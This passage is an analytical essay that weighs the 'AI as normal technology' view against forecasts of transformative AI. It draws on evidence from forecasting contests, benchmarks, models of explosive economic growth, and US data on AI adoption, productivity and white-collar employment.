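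He also doubts that self-driving cars took two decades to develop because of a limit set by the outside world. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. He concludes that development was slow because AI learns much less than a person does from the same amount of experience, which developers may be able to fix. The comparison is a little generous to AI, since a teenager starts with 16 years of experience of moving objects and other people. But it shows that better AI could weaken a limit that Narayanan and Kapoor treat as external.

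Finally, Alexander sees no reason for progress to stop near the level of the best humans. He considers that as foolish as concluding that nothing can go faster than 25 miles an hour because the fastest person can't. Experts in 1980 might have said that professional pundits predicted world events as well as anyone could. Researchers then found "superforecasters" who were better, and later learned to combine many people's forecasts. His remaining objections are about safety and policy.

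Narayanan and Kapoor reply in the guide that Alexander mostly talks past them, because the disagreements he treats as central are not the ones they consider important. He is surprised that they hardly discuss self-improvement, but they see little to discuss because they think it can't remove the limits outside the system. He argues that evolution did not make people as good as possible at forecasting, but they never said it had. They agree that people will continue to improve as their data, training and tools do. They deny only that AI will gain the kind of advantage in forecasting that it has in chess, where more computation helps enormously.

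The reply is fair about forecasting, since Alexander does attribute to Narayanan and Kapoor a biological limit that they reject. It is weaker on AI companies. If those companies can reach superintelligence with little outside help, slow adoption elsewhere won't prevent it, so Narayanan and Kapoor need to show that outside limits would stop the companies. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, makes many of the same objections and suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may explain some of its popularity, but it doesn't affect whether the essay is right.

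### Can AI predict world events better than people?

Narayanan and Kapoor made the testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They think so much of what happens in the world depends on chance that good forecasters are already close to the limit of what can be predicted. They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

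In September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). In this contest, run by the forecasting website Metaculus, people and AI systems compete to predict a wide variety of events. The interim standings for August, reported in de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), already had a bot in first place, ahead of a person, and bots in five of the top ten places. De Neufville has an interest in the result because he works with a company that makes one of the competing systems, but a year earlier he had argued that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

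The Cup ranks individual competitors, and winning a single season takes some luck as well as skill. The prediction was particularly about teams, so a better test is another Metaculus contest, which compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' score against the professionals in each season. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals won.

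| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in the summer was tiny compared with how much the scores varied from question to question. The p-value was 0.935, meaning two equally good teams would end up at least this far apart about 94 percent of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the near tie depended on choosing the best bots.

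The prediction has therefore survived so far, because a tie is not a win for AI. But the bots closed almost the whole gap in about a year, as both sides would expect by this point. The bots should level off near the professionals' scores if people are close to the limit, but pass them and keep improving if Alexander is right that the human level is nothing special. Similarly, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July that AI models and superforecasters were probably level on the institute's own benchmark.

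Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now "equal or beat" the best people on traditional questions. He regards conditional questions, such as how a Democratic election victory would change the chance of a stock market crash, as an open problem. Governments need answers to conditional questions when they choose between policies, so results on traditional questions may overstate how useful AI forecasters are.

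The contests also cover more than geopolitics. One question in the spring was how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, and AI could be better at predicting car deliveries than wars.

A fair test also has to limit which tools the human team may use. The original prediction allowed only simple tools, but Narayanan and Kapoor write in the guide that better AI will often make people better forecasters too. If the team could use any AI system, they could copy the best bot's answers and never fall far behind, which would make the prediction almost impossible to refute.

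### Tests and useful work

Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against judging AI by benchmarks, because they think that the easier a task is to measure, the less it tends to resemble the work professionals do. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10 percent of people taking the American bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. Sorting legal requests by subject is easy to grade because each request has a right answer. Arguing a case is much harder to benchmark because good lawyers can disagree about how to do it, but automating it would change the profession far more.

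Epoch AI's office tasks avoid much of this problem because they came from real work. No model met the standard for an employee in the November 2026 results, so that month's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was a poor guide to AI's office skills. Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted this result.

Epoch's grading is limited evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view, however. A model that can't replace an employee may still save one many hours. Measuring that requires comparing professionals who use AI with professionals who don't, which Epoch did not do. The grading also covers one small organisation at one moment. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the gap between tests and useful work to last, because so much of what people know at work is unwritten. If new models kept failing the same tasks for several more years, that would support their view far more than a single round of grading.

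Even an AI that does a task as well as a person may not take over the job. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades. Narayanan says the reason doesn't seem to be that radiologists are better than AI at any particular skill. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

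### What both camps agree on

In November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the people behind *AI 2027* published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Its most important points are about "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything they do, but faster and more cheaply. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. They also agree that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the world will not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would then have failed or stopped being useful.

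The two camps also jointly forecast that AI would match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, but said they wouldn't be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight in 2029. They agreed that AI would be at least as important as the internet, that it should not control critical systems, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous.

One of their shared forecasts already looks too cautious. They expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. By the end of 2026 it had solved famous problems in mathematics and open problems in theoretical physics. The forecast could still be right only if "independently" means that AI must also choose the problems without people. The mistake doesn't favour either camp, but it suggests that even people who expected rapid progress underestimated it.

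The two groups still disagree about when strong AGI will arrive and what it will take to build it. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. They think developers can't create strong AGI in a laboratory, for instance by making language models larger, because it would have to learn from long use in the real world. *AI 2027* argues that AI systems that do AI research could reach strong AGI much faster. If a company built strong AGI mostly on its own computers, Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong about what it takes to build it, even if no hospital or factory had started using it yet.

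## Could economic growth break from its long trend?

If AI turned out to matter as much as farming or industry did, economic growth should eventually break from its long trend. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) relays Stanford economist Charles Jones's observation that electricity, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived in that time, apparently without changing the long-run rate. They may even have been necessary to keep it at 2 percent. An ordinary general-purpose technology, even an important one, would therefore leave the trend about where it is.

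Researchers often define *explosive growth* as growth of at least 30 percent a year. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) requires world output to be at least 30 percent above its highest level in any earlier year, so a rebound from a disaster doesn't count. An economy growing by 30 percent a year doubles in 2.6 years, compared with 35 years at 2 percent.

Growth measures only the size and speed of a change, not whether people or machines are in charge. Either could be in charge whether output rises by 2 percent a year or by 30 percent. Output can also miss much of what people value. Jones suggests that AI might give the average person several more decades of healthy life, which could matter more than its effect on national income.

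### Two million years of growth

Growth has broken from its trend before. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) used estimates of world output going back two million years to divide economic history into periods, each with its own steady growth rate.

| Mode | Time for output to double | Start of dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 2 million BC |
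| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The economy grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. If another mode of growth brought a similar jump, output would double every one to two and a half weeks.

The 6.3 years in the last row is a projection. World output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, and he thought the economy was in a slow transition to the faster rate. Instead, the next doubling took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019. A simpler version of his model, which puts the industrial doubling time at 15 years, has been more accurate. Using only data up to 1900, it predicts that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and output actually grew 37-fold. This version gives the next mode a doubling time of under three weeks to four years. Even four years would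 mean growth of 19 percent a year. But the forecast is based on a handful of past transitions, and in a later version of the paper Hanson writes only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

### One equation for all of history

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, replaced the separate modes with a single process, in which growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. Without the random shocks that he adds, it is

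dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

Here Y is world output, t is time and a is a constant. Dividing both sides by Y gives a growth rate of aY^b. If b is zero, the growth rate never changes. If b is positive, the rate rises with output, and each doubling takes 2^(−b) times as long as the one before.

Roodman estimates b at 0.55 from data going back to 10,000 BC, so each doubling takes about 68 percent as long as the last. After a doubling that took 20 years, the next three would take about 14, 9 and 6 years. Because the times shrink by a constant proportion, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period, in this case 43 years. The exact solution shows the same thing:

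Y = (Y₀^(−b) − abt)^(−1/b)

Y₀ is initial output. When abt reaches Y₀^(−b), the term in brackets falls to zero and output becomes infinite. In Roodman's full model, the median date for this is 2047.

He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, not as a forecast of infinite output, which would break the laws of physics. Output could rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or it could collapse if growth destroyed something it depends on, such as natural resources. Taking the equation's dates literally is risky. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted it to world population and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026.

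Their forecast failed because the feedback between population and output weakened. For much of history, more people meant more ideas, which everyone could use. More ideas meant more output, and more output fed more people. But as countries grew rich, families had fewer children. In the United States, population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s.

### How good are the ancient figures?

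In Slate Star Codex's *1960*, Alexander imagines an economist in ancient Egypt who plots the trend and predicts infinite growth around the early twenty-first century. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, objects that nobody has reliable figures for the ancient part of the graph. Many researchers rely on estimates that the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993. As far as Garfinkel can tell, the estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. The best archaeological data he examined counted weakly against steady acceleration. A single jump around the industrial revolution fits the evidence at least as well.

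A reply on the same page accepts that a 50 percent error in the population estimate for the year 1 could change whether growth appears to have sped up afterwards. But it argues that bad data are not evidence for a single jump, and that growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the figures are better. Roodman points out in his own reply that Garfinkel mostly tests whether b equals 1, while any b above zero leads to an explosion. He accepts that growth may have sped up in episodes and that all of them may be over. Karnofsky, who uses accelerating growth in his case for the most important century, calls the data a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*.

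Garfinkel's criticism is strong enough that the 2047 date deserves little weight. Even so, the growth rate rose a great deal around the industrial revolution, so it isn't fixed.

Recent data show no sign of acceleration. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that productivity rises by a similar amount each year, rather than by a similar percentage. If productivity replaced output in Roodman's equation, b would equal −1, and the growth rate would fall as the economy advanced. But people did nearly all the research behind this growth, so the data can't show what would happen if machines did it.

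### How AI could restart the feedback

Rich countries don't turn extra output into extra people, but they could turn it into extra machines. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, model AI as the latest form of automation and let it help produce both goods and ideas. If machines could replace people in both, the old loop would start again:

1. Firms spend part of their output on chips and machines that do the work of people.
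2. The larger workforce produces more, so firms can buy still more machines.
3. Some of the AI workers do research, and their ideas make all the others more productive.

Erdil and Besiroglu show why this loop would speed up. Suppose that doubling the number of machines, including those that run AI workers, doubles the output of goods. Doubling the effort that goes into research has a smaller effect, because ideas get harder to find. On their preferred estimate it eventually raises productivity by about 25 percent. Doubling everything would therefore multiply output by

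2 × 1.25 = 2.5

Here b is positive, meaning that the economy gets back more than it put in. It would still be positive if doubling the machines raised the output of goods by only a little over 60 percent.

Growth could be explosive even without new ideas if AI workers were cheap. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the computing to replace one worker would cost about $15,000, assuming that AI needs as much computation as a brain and that a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. An economy that invested at least a fifth of its income in AI workers and other capital would then grow by more than 30 percent a year. If a brain performs ten times as many operations, explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices, though the price of computation was halving about every two and a half years. The estimate also leaves out the cost of robots. They calculate that all the world's computing hardware in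 2023 could have run at most 100 million such workers, fewer than the American labour force.

Governments could interrupt the loop, but Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England tried to protect its industrial methods by banning the export of machines and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers defeated both bans. This is good evidence that profitable technology spreads across borders, but weaker evidence about domestic rules. A requirement that a doctor approve every treatment, for example, could slow a whole industry even when the technology is available.

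Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes an unlikely but much worse outcome in which highly capable AI makes output fall. In this scenario, a few companies come to control most of the world's intellectual work, democratic institutions break down, and people stop learning skills because they can't compete with machines.

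### Bottlenecks and the last tasks

The feedback loop is only as strong as the share of work that machines can do. A small model shows why. Let X be the output of the tasks that machines do and Z the output of the tasks that still need people. The letter a now stands for the weight of the automated tasks in the economy:

Y = 1/(a/X + (1 − a)/Z)

X, Y and Z all start at 1. Z stays at 1 because people don't get any faster, while X grows. As X becomes very large, a/X approaches zero and Y approaches 1/(1 − a).

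| Weight of automated tasks (a) | Output when X = 10 | Output when X = 100 | Output as X grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | No limit |

If half the work is automated, output can at most double, however good the machines are. Raising the automated share from 90 to 99 percent raises the limit on output tenfold, and automating the last 1 percent removes it. Almost all of the possible gain therefore comes from the last tasks, which are probably the hardest to automate.

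The bottleneck is visible in prices. When a is 0.9 and X is 100, machine-made goods are so cheap that people spend 92 percent of their money on the tenth of tasks that humans still do. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. According to Aghion and colleagues, whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve" holds growth back.

A critic could reject two of the model's assumptions. The first is that Z stays at 1. If machines took over 90 percent of tasks, the people and equipment they replaced could move to the remaining 10 percent. Each of those tasks would then have ten times as many resources, Z would rise to 10, and the ceiling on output would rise from 10 to 100. Erdil and Besiroglu get their 100-fold increase this way. If the change took less than about 17 years, growth would average more than 30 percent a year, even with people still doing a tenth of all tasks. If it took a century,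 growth would average under 5 percent a year. The 100-fold figure assumes that displaced workers, such as an accountant who moves to a kindergarten, are as productive as the staff already there.

The other assumption is about how well more of one thing makes up for a shortage of another. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, which is 0.5 in the formula above. A lower value makes bottlenecks worse. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use 0.3 for the American economy and calculate what infinitely productive machines would add if nothing else changed. Software makes up about 2 percent of GDP, so making it infinitely cheap would raise output by less than 1 percent (and by 2 percent if the elasticity were 0.5). They then suppose that AI takes over all cognitive work, to which they assign a third of GDP:

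(1/(1 − 1/3))^(0.3/0.7) ≈ 1.19

Output rises by 19 percent (printed as 18 in the paper). With an elasticity of 0.5, output would rise by 50 percent, and with 0.75 it would more than triple.

The 19 percent is low partly because the calculation assumes the displaced workers stay idle. If they and their equipment moved to the remaining two-thirds of the economy and were just as productive there, output would rise by nearly 80 percent. That is an upper limit, since many workers would be less productive in their new jobs, but it shows that the result depends on retraining as well as on machines. Either gain would happen only once, and if it were spread over 20 years, growth would be far from explosive.

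Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may keep some work for decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten class. With the elasticity of substitution they use, if people always did 5 percent of tasks, infinite automation of the rest would multiply output by about 3.6. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people improve at those last tasks. If machines eventually did everything, growth would explode. Neither economics nor the history of automation can settle which will happen, because it depends on what robots and AI systems will be able to do and on what people will let them do.

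### Low forecasts and high ones

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made an influential low estimate. Acemoglu (2024), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, relies on Hulten's theorem, which holds that a saving in one part of the economy raises total productivity in proportion to that part's share of GDP. If firms save 10 percent on tasks that make up 5 percent of the economy, productivity rises by 0.5 percent. His calculation has three steps:

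1. About 20 percent of tasks, weighted by their share of GDP, are exposed to AI.
2. Firms will find it worthwhile to use AI for about 23 percent of those tasks within ten years, which makes 0.20 × 0.23 = 0.046, or 4.6 percent of the economy.
3. AI cuts the cost of these tasks by a little over 14 percent on average, so productivity rises by 0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066.

Daron Acemoglu estimates a gain of 0.66 percent over a decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. His estimate is the product of several numbers, so moderate changes to each can change the result a lot. If half of all tasks were exposed to AI, firms used AI for half of those, and they saved 28 percent on them, the gain would be 7 percent. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and estimated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his.

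*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Acemoglu's estimate is presented as covering all of AI's effects on the economy but excludes the most important ones. The criticism is fair, because the estimate values AI by how much it lowers the cost of existing tasks. That is a reasonable way to value a chatbot that drafts letters, but it omits the value of an AI system that discovers a new material or helps to design its successor. The estimate is therefore not evidence against a threshold that would come about through research.

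Jones and Tonetti do include research. They found that at least 87 percent of American productivity growth since 1950 would not have happened if machines had improved as they did but had never taken over new tasks. They used ChatGPT's research tool to measure how fast automation happened, a step they call "heroic". They then simulated two futures in which automation helps to produce ideas and the ideas speed up automation.

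In the first simulation, AI continues the historical pattern. Growth rises only to 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than on the old trend. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and incomes become infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The second simulation begins with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the American trend, so the real economy isn't yet on that path.

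Other economists' forecasts are closer to the first simulation. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median forecast in every group was annual US growth of 2.5 percent, compared with official and private forecasts of about 2 percent for the medium term and 1.7 percent for the long term.

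InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026) reports that the economists gave, on average, a 61 percent chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. The survey also asked them to suppose that progress was rapid and that AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by that year. Even then, they forecast growth of 3.3 percent in 2030 and 3.5 percent in 2050 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). They expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62.6 to 55 percent by 2050, a large change in employment without a break in growth.

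At the other extreme, Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040.

| Forecast | Growth | What it assumes about automation |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Under 0.07 points a year extra, for ten years | AI makes about 5 percent of tasks cheaper and doesn't speed up research |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.7 points a year extra, for ten years | Some of Acemoglu's inputs are too low |
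| Jones and Tonetti, historical pattern | 2.5 percent in 2075 | Machines take over tasks and research at roughly the old pace |
| Surveyed economists, rapid progress | 3.5 percent in 2050 | AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030 |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer industry's pace | Nearly 10 percent in 2040 | Machines improve about as fast everywhere as in computing |
| Bayesian Investor | At least 30 percent by 2040 | Automation comes earlier than Jones and Tonetti consider |

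Assumptions about AI's ability explain less of this range than one might expect. The surveyed economists assumed for the sake of argument that machines would be better than people at most tasks within five years, and still forecast about a third of the growth in Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement to bottlenecks, which economists treat as serious constraints. The worked example shows that automating most tasks can still leave a low ceiling on output. But the economists' forecast of 3.5 percent also requires the remaining tasks to stay hard to automate for another twenty years, even with machines that surpass people at most things available to work on the problem. That is more plausible if the obstacles are laws, customs or a preference for human company than if they are technical.

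Jones is less certain of slow growth than his first simulation might suggest. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will accelerate growth, though he expects weak links to slow the process.

Growth statistics may take a long time to show who is right. Jones and Tonetti extend the historical pattern into the future under three assumptions: machines eventually do every task, 3 percent of tasks stay human forever, or the human share shrinks toward zero without reaching it. Growth is practically identical in all three cases for 75 years. The division of income eventually differs much more. The owners of the machines receive all of it if machines take over every task, while almost all of it goes to the people who do the remaining tasks if some stay human forever.

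## How fast is AI spreading, and what has it changed in the economy so far?

National growth figures may take decades to show whether AI is a threshold or another technology, so the early evidence has to come from narrower measures, such as how many people use AI, for how long and in which jobs. Published figures for AI adoption range from about 6 percent to 88 percent. They can all be right, because "adoption" can mean at least four things: having tried AI, using it regularly, using it for a large share of working hours, or reorganising work around it.

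### From trying AI to working differently

The largest figures come from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field published in April. It reports that 88 percent of organisations use AI, a count that can include a company where one department uses a chatbot. It also reports that generative AI, which produces text, images and code, reached 53 percent of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. It ranks the United States 24th in the world, at 28.3 percent. The 53 and 28.3 percent figures almost certainly come from different measures, because a world average of 53 percent would hardly be possible if only 23 countries were above 28.3.

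The most detailed American data come from the Real-Time Population Survey, in which the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming survey a representative sample of adults under 65 every quarter. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) gives their broadest count, and the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives figures for weekly use and working hours.

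| Measure | Latest figure | Source | Personal computer or internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any use | 62% of US adults under 65, May 2026 | St. Louis Fed | About half of US adults were online in 2000, five years after the internet opened fully to commercial traffic |
| Regular use at work | 39.2% of US workers in the previous week, second quarter of 2026 | The FRED Blog | About a quarter of US workers used a computer at work in 1984, three years after IBM launched its PC |
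| Share of working hours | 6.3% of US work hours, second quarter of 2026 | The FRED Blog | Surveys in the 1980s mostly asked whether people used a computer, not for how long |
| Reorganised work | No direct figure, but under 10% for AI agents in nearly all business functions, April 2026 | Stanford HAI | US productivity growth picked up about 14 years after the IBM PC |

Other surveys find less use. In the Federal Reserve's October 2025 household survey, reported by The Washington Times (2026), one worker in four used generative AI on the job. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found that 27 percent of workers had used it in the previous week but only 10 percent on every workday. The paper also compared how fast technologies spread after their first mass-market products. Generative AI had spread at work about as fast as the PC and, including use at home,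 faster than either the PC or the internet.

The 6.3 percent is an average over everyone, including people who never use AI. If users work the same hours as other people, those who used AI in a given week used it for about 16 percent of their work time, or a little over six hours of a 40-hour week.

Bick and his colleagues call adoption widespread but shallow. They showed nearly 14,000 workers the ten most important tasks in their occupations and asked which ones they regularly used AI for. In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But under 3 percent of tasks have an adoption rate of at least 50 percent among the people who do them, and none has a rate above 70 percent. People in the same job tend to use AI for different tasks, which suggests that individuals are experimenting more than employers are redesigning jobs.

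In some occupations, AI use differs sharply from what workers' tasks would predict. Based on their tasks, 61 percent of medical secretaries should be using AI, but only 16.8 percent do. The St. Louis Fed article points to privacy rules and the consequences of errors in such work, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But 49 percent of laundry and dry-cleaning workers use AI, about twice the predicted share. Alexander's point that people can adopt AI without waiting for an institution's permission seems to apply well beyond doctors.

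### Are the headline figures misleading?

Narayanan and Kapoor think so. They object in their essay that the comparison with the PC leaves out how many hours people use each technology, and how much more a PC cost than a chatbot that runs on a device people already own. In his talk *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan compared the claim that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI with an estimate that they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. That much use would raise labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percent. The latest figure for the share of work hours is well above 3.5 percent, though still small.

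They also point out in their guide that almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users were using them on a given day. This is little evidence about whether people get what they want from AI, because someone who wants a recipe or a polite email doesn't need a reasoning model. But it does show that the best available model can be very different from what most people are using.

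The usual reply is that spending has risen too, and people rarely pay much for something they only dabble in. According to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), Anthropic's revenue was $16.95 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. Most of it came from charges for tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Because these charges depend on how much customers use the model, they are better evidence of heavy use than subscription fees, which customers may pay without using the service.

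Growth has since slowed. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also returned to an operating loss. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, as cited in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). That was roughly the same as two months before and about 20 percent below the company's plan. Revenue had grown by 50 percent between the second and third quarters, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

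Annualised revenue is an informal estimate of what a company would earn in a year at the rate it earned in a quarter, a month or even a day. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its figure. Landymore writes that the company combines income from active subscriptions with a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year.

Two months of flat revenue at OpenAI don't show that AI has stopped spreading, because customers disliked its new model and some probably went to Google or Anthropic. Revenue can also overstate AI's spread, since newer models often use more tokens on the same request, which can raise a customer's bill without any more work getting done. Still, a twelvefold increase in revenue in a year is too large for higher token use to explain. It shows that people are doing more than trying AI out, but it is a poor measure of how much the economy has changed.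 If Anthropic earned revenue at its third-quarter rate for a full year and OpenAI earned $50 billion, their combined revenue would be about $118 billion, or roughly a tenth of a percent of world output.

### Output and productivity

Stanford HAI's report gives productivity gains from AI of 14 to 26 percent in studies of customer support and software development, with weaker or even negative effects on tasks that require more judgement.

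The best available figure for the whole workforce is the time people say AI saves them. Bick and his colleagues ask each worker who used AI in the past week how many extra hours the same work would have taken without it. The reported savings came to 2.2 percent of all work hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 1.6 percent in late 2024. If people spent all of that time on further work, AI would have been adding about 0.4 percentage points a year to labour productivity. This is well above Acemoglu's forecast of under 0.07 points and below Aghion and Bunel's 0.7, though the comparison is rough because they forecast a broader kind of productivity. The true gain is probably smaller, since people guess at the hours they save and may not spend all of them working. An effect this small is also hard to see in national statistics, which often swing by more from one quarter to the next.

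GDP also leaves out some of the benefit, because it includes very little of the value consumers get from free tools. Stanford HAI's report estimates that generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to American consumers by early 2026, equal to about half a percent of US GDP.

Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that US output in finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services kept growing for three years while employment in those industries fell. Together they produce more than 40 percent of US GDP and employ about 20 percent of US workers. Gad Levanon, chief economist of the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, attributes most of a recent surge in national productivity to them.

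AI can't have started the surge. According to Axios, companies found in 2023 that they had hired too many people during the pandemic boom, and then streamlined their work to manage with fewer. They began to save labour with AI, or to cut staff because they expected to, only in 2025 and 2026. The surge is therefore weak evidence about AI, even though it reflects a real change in office work.

### The productivity J-curve

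A technology can also lower measured productivity before raising it. Suppose a firm has 100 employees who make 100 units a week, and it takes ten of them off their usual work to redesign the business around AI. Output falls to 90 while the payroll stays the same, so measured productivity drops by 10 percent. The ten are producing valuable new routines and trained staff, but national accounts mostly don't count these as output. When the redesign is finished, the 100 employees make 120 units a week. Measured productivity has risen by a third from its low point, although the firm is only 20 percent more productive than when it began. On a graph, the dip and the climb look like a J, so the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named the pattern the *productivity J-curve*.

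Computers are the usual precedent for a technology that spreads before it raises productivity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow said that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Productivity growth in the United States rose by about a percentage point in the second half of the 1990s, after firms had spent years reorganising to use computers, much as factory owners had to do with electricity.

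There are signs of a similar investment in AI. Workers who have used it for at least six months use it for more of their tasks, which suggests that learning takes time. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) find that adoption in Europe and the United States is associated with how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage its use. Similarly, according to data from the consultancy PwC reported in Fortune (2026), the companies that get the most from AI are redesigning how work gets done. Even a modest investment could hide much of the gain from AI. If the average worker spent 1 percent of working time learning to use AI and rearranging work around it, that would cancel nearly half of the 2.2 percent saved.

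But nobody has measured how much time firms spend on this. Without that number, low productivity growth could mean either that firms are investing heavily in AI or that AI is not much use, so the J-curve can be used to explain away any disappointing result. Productivity has also been rising in white-collar industries, where one would expect to see a dip. The J-curve is a good reason not to write AI off in 2026, but it does little to show that a boom is coming.

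### The missing office jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute published a report with RAISE US, an organisation that Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary, helped to found. They found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the 2005 to 2019 trend would predict. If that trend had continued, there would be about 33.4 million such jobs, compared with the actual 31.9 million (Irwin and Brown 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*).

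The result depends heavily on the starting year. In February, Axios reported a gap of 2.3 million jobs, based on the trend from 2010 to 2019. That period leaves out the recession of 2008 and 2009, so its trend is steeper and more jobs seem to be missing.

The researchers write that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place", and the figures support this. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since its peak in April 2023, less than half of its shortfall from the trend, so most of the missing jobs are ones that employers never added. A wave of layoffs should also have raised claims for unemployment benefits, but these were historically low in June, according to Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026). In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3 to 8 percent below its recent average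 in the year to June 2026, while in the wider economy it hardly changed.

AI is only one possible cause. The researchers themselves mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, cites two papers that found hiring in occupations exposed to AI began to fall after the Federal Reserve started raising rates in March 2022 but before ChatGPT came out that November. Remote work may also have made beginners less worth hiring, because they learn more slowly away from experienced colleagues.

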